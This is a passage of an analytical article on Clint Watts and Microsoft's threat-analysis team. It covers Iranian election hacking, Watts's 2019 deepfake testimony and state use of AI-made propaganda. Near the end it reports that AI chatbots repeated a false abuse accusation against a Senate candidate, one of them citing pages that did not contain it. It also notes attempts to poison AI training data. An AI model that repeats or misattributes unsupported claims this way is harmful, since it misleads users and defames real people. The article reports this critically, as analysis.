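MTAC's finding on Iran has more outside support. In Microsoft's *Iran targeting 2024 US election* (2024), Watts wrote that groups connected to the Iranian government were preparing to influence the presidential election and trying to gather intelligence on the campaigns. The Record's *Iranian hackers ramping up US election interference, Microsoft warns* called the findings the first public evidence for warnings that American officials had given for months. In a statement carried by The National (2024), Iran's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement.

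The full report, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), described four groups. The most serious case involved Mint Sandstorm, a group Microsoft attributed to the intelligence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its hackers had taken over the email account of a former senior adviser. In June they used it to send a senior official on a presidential campaign what looked like a forwarded message. The link in it sent the reader through a domain the hackers controlled before opening the expected page. Microsoft did not name the campaign or the official, or report whether the attempt had worked.

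| Group | What Microsoft reported in August 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mint Sandstorm | Phishing email to a campaign official; failed login to a former candidate's account | US agencies blamed Iran for hacking aimed at Trump's campaign; prosecutors charged three Iranians |
| Storm-2035 | Four fake news sites aimed at American voters on the left and right | The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA covered the sites in an October warning, according to Microsoft |
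| Peach Sandstorm | Break-in to a low-level account at a swing-state county government | No mention in the agencies' August statement or the announcement of charges |
| Sefid Flood | Preparations to impersonate American activists, possibly to intimidate or incite violence | No mention in those documents or in Microsoft's own October report |

On 19 August the ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA jointly blamed Iran for the attempts to compromise Trump's campaign. They were confident that Iranians had sought access to people close to both parties' campaigns. In a second joint statement on 18 September, the agencies (ODNI, 2024) added that the hackers had emailed stolen Trump material to people then working with Joe Biden's campaign. They had no information that any recipients had replied.

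Nine days later prosecutors announced charges against three IRGC employees. According to the Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for 'Hack-and-Leak' Operation*, the men began breaking into the personal accounts of people linked to one campaign around May. Between 27 June and 3 July they sent stolen material to three people they believed were connected to the rival campaign. From late July to the end of August they offered journalists documents about potential vice-presidential candidates. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced them.

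The announcement doesn't mention Mint Sandstorm or the email Microsoft described, but it alleges that the men sent phishing emails from accounts they had already taken over. That matches the method Microsoft reported, and the dates fit too. Given this and the agencies' statements, Microsoft's central claim about Iranian hacking is very likely correct.

The confirmation was only partly independent. *Intelligence agencies, CISA confirm Iranian threat to U.S. elections* (Friedman, 2024) noted that the August statement followed disclosures by Microsoft and Google. The Justice Department thanked both companies for their help with the case. However, the FBI had also been in contact with the victims, and the intelligence agencies have their own sources.

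The charges also complicate a contrast Watts and his team had drawn between Iran and Russia. In a report carried by Boise State Public Radio (2024), he described Russia as "very focused on shaping the outcome of the election". MTAC had written that Iran aimed its cyberattacks more at the conduct of elections than at swaying voters. But if the allegations are true, the Iranian hackers were trying to damage one candidate before the vote, much as Russia had done with stolen emails in 2016.

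### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some kinds of MTAC's evidence more fully than others. Anyone could visit the Storm-2035 sites, such as Nio Thinker, which mocked Trump for liberal readers, and Savannah Time, which posed as a conservative local paper. The security firm Mandiant had written about another site in the network, EvenPolitics, in 2022. An outside researcher could expose the plagiarism by comparing the sites' articles with the American publications they copied, but this would not show that the operators were Iranian.

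Usually only the hacker, the target and the service provider have direct evidence of a phishing email or a failed login. Microsoft also withheld the name of the swing-state county whose account Peach Sandstorm had entered. There are good reasons for such secrecy, as there were with Hamilton 68's list, but readers must then trust a company that sells security products and benefits when its warnings attract attention.

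Microsoft made its claims easier to judge by admitting gaps. It wrote that it needed more evidence to decide whether the failed login to the former candidate's account was related to the election, since Mint Sandstorm regularly targets senior politicians for other reasons. It was similarly unsure about the county break-in, because the hackers had been trying passwords on many organisations and went no further once inside.

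Watts's blog post was a little less careful than the report. He attributed all the activity to groups connected with the Iranian government, whereas the report called Sefid Flood "Iran-linked" and listed its affiliation as unknown. He kept the doubt about the county. The difference is much smaller than that between Hamilton 68's methodology and its publicity, and readers could find the fuller version in the report published with the post.

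### Television work and current position

While running the team, Watts also worked as a television commentator. An undated Council of Europe biography describes him as MTAC's general manager and "currently" a national security contributor for NBC News and MSNBC. A Milken Institute biography from when the team was still called DTAC also lists a contributor's role alongside his Microsoft job.

Mediaite's *MSNBC National Security Contributor* reported that Watts told the MSNBC presenter Nicolle Wallace that the biggest risk to the country came "from the last person that was inside the White House", meaning Trump. The segment probably dates from 2021, before Watts joined Microsoft, because they were discussing a theory that Trump would soon replace Biden in office. Watts thought Trump's loss of access to Twitter and Facebook had made it harder for him to rally his supporters, but that the danger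 would grow if the conspiracy theories picked up and large audiences gathered again.

Trump's supporters could reasonably ask whether someone with those views would treat his campaign fairly. MTAC's choice of subjects in 2024 doesn't suggest that it favoured the Democrats. It reported Russian videos about Harris, but also Iranian hacking that turned out to be aimed at Trump's campaign and Chinese attacks on Republican candidates for Congress. This is only modest reassurance, since outsiders can't see what the team chose not to publish. Watts ended his August post by promising that Microsoft "will not endorse a candidate or political party", but he did not mention his own television work.

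Watts's position in late 2026 is harder to establish. His most recent signed post on Microsoft's policy blog dates from 23 October 2024, when MTAC published its last report before the election. The Council of Europe's biography of him was still online in June 2026, and Microsoft still listed him as general manager on the blog's author page that July.

Neither page shows that he still held the job, because the biography has no date and the blog attaches the title to old posts. Microsoft has changed those titles at least once, since the Charlie Hebdo post refers to DTAC in its text but now has an MTAC byline. A separate Microsoft page about MTAC, online in March 2026, does not name a head. No announcement of his departure or of a successor is known, and the lack of newer posts is not evidence that he left.

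## Deepfakes: his 2019 warning and what his team later found

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Many misleading videos don't need AI. Some use an actor to play a witness, and others are genuine footage with a false caption. In 2019 a video crudely edited by hand to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, look drunk drew millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. Some people called it a "cheapfake".

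Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, opened a hearing on 13 June 2019 with that example. *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) is the committee's transcript. Watts testified alongside Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI; Danielle Citron, a law professor; and David Doermann, who had run a Pentagon research programme on detecting manipulated media.

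### Whom he expected to use them, and on whom

In his written statement, *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, Watts (2019) expected Russia to keep acquiring the technology and suspected that China would join it and might overtake it. China's AI rivalled America's, and the country held huge amounts of data, some of it stolen from the United States. He thought both countries would use deepfakes to discredit dissidents and foreign critics, stir up fear and conflict in democracies, and distort what Americans and their allies took to be real.

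Watts reasoned that each new medium, from text to speech to video, engages people more deeply than the last. A false video therefore provokes stronger emotions and is very hard to refute once people believe it.

In the near term, he warned of violence. False rumours on WhatsApp had already led to violence in India, and he told the committee that the unrest at the American embassy in Cairo and the consulate in Benghazi could have been far more damaging if fake video or audio had accompanied it. Over the longer term he feared apathy, because people who can't tell fact from fiction end up believing everything or nothing, and those who believe nothing may stop taking part in politics or volunteering for the army. He suggested watching for this over the next 10 to 15 years.

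Watts thought American diplomats and soldiers abroad would be prime targets. He worried most about audiences in developing countries, where people had gone straight from conversation to social media with no filter in between, and about older Americans. They knew how a newspaper was produced but had less practice than their children at judging sources online.

He also warned that the greatest threat might come from inside the United States and from the private sector, including corporations, public relations firms and well-funded activists. Citron described how people in India circulated a fake sex video of the journalist Rana Ayyub in April 2018, along with her home address, and she withdrew from online platforms for several months.

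### What he asked of government and platforms

Watts made six recommendations:

1. Congress should bar officials and agencies from making or distributing manipulated content.
2. Policymakers and social media companies should agree on standards of accountability that protect anonymous speech but not fakes posted from fake accounts.
3. Government and industry should develop digital signatures that record when and where someone made a recording.
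4. Platforms should label synthetic content consistently.
5. The government should track who can make deepfakes, and the State and Defense Departments should prepare responses to smears and violence abroad.
6. Public agencies and companies should teach people to recognise fakes.

He told the committee that the fifth was the most pressing, though he had written that public awareness might be the best protection.

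Citron thought platforms should have removed the Pelosi video. Watts didn't want them to remove every fake, and cited the satirical site The Onion, which had used doctored pictures of Joe Biden waxing a car outside the White House. He proposed a triage system. Platforms would send a video to human reviewers if it was spreading unusually fast, might lead to violence, or concerned elected officials or public institutions. For example, if a video had 4,000 shares after 10 minutes and 16,000 after 15, a person would look at it, add context and perhaps limit its spread.

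This would protect satire better than a ban, but many people would see a fake before anyone reviewed it. Clark expected that only a tiny minority of those who watched the Pelosi video would ever learn it was doctored.

Watts also wanted the government to rebut fakes quickly. When Russian outlets spread false stories about the Incirlik airbase in 2016, he said, officials should have turned on the cameras there. Representative Jim Himes objected that someone could fake the camera feed too. Watts replied that this was why he wanted digital signatures, though he admitted that the technology was "not quite there yet". Schiff raised the harder case of a fake recording of a phone call, which a politician can't disprove by showing where they were, because the call could have taken place at any time.

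Watts told Representative Will Hurd that only the American government had the tools to attribute these operations. But three years later he joined Microsoft, where his team regularly attributed them, though it published only part of its evidence.

### What he said in 2024

By September 2024, after MTAC had logged hundreds of uses of AI by Russia, Iran and China over 14 months, Watts sounded much less alarmed than in 2019. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him telling the Billington CyberSecurity Summit that "audiences have been remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds". Breaking Defense quoted him making a similar point about text, saying that language models let propagandists make more of everything, "but it doesn't mean it'll be very good."

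This was a partial reversal, as he had praised the American public in 2019 for challenging falsehoods. But he had also warned then that fakes would be highly convincing, and by 2024 he thought how convincing they were depended on four conditions.

**Public or private viewing.** Watts said that people tend to be duped when they are alone. This is probably because in a public thread only one viewer needs to spot the flaw and point it out. He added that the more people have watched someone, the more they notice when a fake of that person isn't quite right, which makes fakes of familiar figures such as Vladimir Putin or a presidential candidate easier to spot.

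The preference bubbles he described in his 2018 book make it harder to accept as a general rule that crowds catch fakes. If doubters keep quiet, a crowd could make a fake more believable. Both claims can be true if the crowds that catch fakes include people from outside the group, but he did not draw that distinction in his reported remarks.

Watts considered fake audio easier to make and more effective than fakes in other media. Listeners have less to check, since there is no face or lip movement to look wrong. His team's election reports that autumn are little help in testing this, because the fakes they describe in detail are videos.

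According to Watts, Russian groups had all tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread-and-butter, small video manipulations". One of MTAC's main examples that year was a Russian campaign against the Paris Olympics that, according to Microsoft, used AI and fake media to spread fear and discredit the International Olympic Committee. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes how Storm-1679, a Russian group that had spent months targeting France and the Games, switched to targeting Kamala Harris in September. Storm-1516, known for staged whistleblower videos, had begun targeting her in late August.

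| Video, 2024 | How its makers produced it | Views Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed Harris supporters attack a person said to be a Trump rally-goer (Storm-1516) | Fake scene; Microsoft did not mention AI | Millions |
| Harris accused of a hit-and-run (Storm-1516) | Actor on screen | No figure |
| New York billboard with false claims about Harris's policies (Storm-1679) | Fake billboard; method not given | Over 100,000 on X in four hours |
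| Harris appears to insult Trump | "AI-enhanced" deepfake | No figure |
| False claims about Tim Walz | Method not given | Over 5 million on X in 24 hours |

These cases support Watts's view that propagandists could do well without deepfakes, but they don't show that small edits work best, because the rally and hit-and-run videos were invented rather than altered from genuine recordings. Two weeks before the election, Microsoft (2024) wrote that Russian groups were still making AI-enhanced videos of Harris, although most of the videos it discussed had attracted very little engagement.

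Watts said that in times of crisis, conflict or competition, people fall for things they normally wouldn't. Propagandists do try to exploit such moments. After the first attempt to assassinate Trump, the Chinese-linked group Storm-1852 began reposting claims that Democrats were involved, and within four to five hours it had released short videos edited from news footage. Microsoft's October post made the narrower claim that manipulated media often travel further and faster at such times. True reports also travel further in a crisis, so a larger audience doesn't show that people have become easier to fool.

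All four conditions come from an analyst's observations, not controlled experiments. MTAC can count only the fakes it recognises, so its records probably leave out the most convincing ones. This matters most for the claim that crowds are good at detecting fakes, because MTAC would never count a fake that fooled everyone. An experiment could test that claim by showing the same clips to two groups, one with public comments and one without, and comparing how many people in each group believed them.

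### The surge of 2025

Microsoft (2025) wrote in its annual Digital Defense Report that the use of AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" in the previous six months. A chart shows the number of AI-made samples that the company attributed to hostile states, but doesn't print the monthly totals. AP (2025) put the July 2025 total at more than 200, more than double the July 2024 total and more than ten times the number seen in 2023. Zhou (2025), writing for California Insider, put it at more than four times the July 2024 total, which is consistent with AP's comparison.

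MTAC described digital copies of trusted news presenters, cloned voices, and attempts to plant propaganda in the data used to train AI models. It also saw the rise of "AI-first" groups, which rely mainly on AI. These groups put out large volumes of material to wear down audiences and detection systems instead of trying for one spectacular fake.

The rising count fits Watts's 2024 remark about making more of everything, and it weakens his suggestion that propagandists were going back to older methods, at least as a description of what came next. It doesn't show that the fakes had become more persuasive. The increase could partly reflect better detection, and most of the samples may have reached almost nobody. In Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats*, MTAC said it judges impact by how many people see the content, how sensitive the subject and timing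 are, and how long the content keeps circulating. On that basis, it estimated that about 5 percent of the groups it tracks cause 95 percent of the impact.

Microsoft published its next annual report on 1 October 2026, covering July 2025 to June 2026. Its opening statement is mainly about how risks from AI, hostile states and cybercrime have become interconnected, and gives no new figure for AI-made propaganda (Microsoft, 2026).

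The evidence so far supports Watts's simplest 2019 forecast, that Russia and China would both use synthetic media against foreign audiences. HSToday summarised a 2024 Microsoft report on China's AI-made videos, memes and fake news presenters. It is less clear whether China has overtaken Russia. The widely viewed election fakes in Microsoft's autumn 2024 reports were Russian.

MTAC counts only material from foreign states, so its figures can't be used to test his warning that the greatest threat might be domestic. The figures also aren't broken down by age, so his concern about older people remains untested. None of the cases here involved a deepfake that set off a riot. The 10 to 15 years he allowed for apathy to develop won't end until 2029 at the earliest.

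### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, accused him of misconduct in a video. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the video as probably AI-generated in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The research company Graphika and others linked it to Storm-1516. In Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published the next day, the man whose identity the video used said he was not the person in it.

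AI tools then spread the falsehood, a route Watts had not mentioned in 2019. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools about accusations of sexual abuse against Talarico. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini and AI Overview repeated the falsehood, although the pages AI Overview cited did not mention it. Brandt attributed this to a "data void", a period when a new claim is already online but reliable reporting about it is not. She thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident, without targeting the chatbots. The month before, Microsoft and Google had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

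The video exposes a gap in Watts's 2024 account of why crowds catch fakes. Voters had seen a lot of Talarico, but that was little help because the fake showed his supposed accuser, whose face and voice hardly any of them would have known. The timing, two weeks before a close election, fits Watts's point about competition. The chatbots' answers fit his concern about people who are alone, since someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees no comments from doubters. But nobody has published figures on how many viewers or chatbot users believed the accusation, so the episode does not confirm either claim.

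It also shows the limits of what he had asked platforms to do. A label or digital signature can warn people who watch the video, but people who read the accusation in a chatbot's answer have no video to inspect and may never see the label. His triage system might have caught the original post sooner, leaving the chatbots less to repeat. Microsoft had a particular reason to be prepared, because his team had been publishing warnings about Storm-1516 since April 2024. Watts has made no known public comment on the episode, or on AI fakes more generally since 2024.
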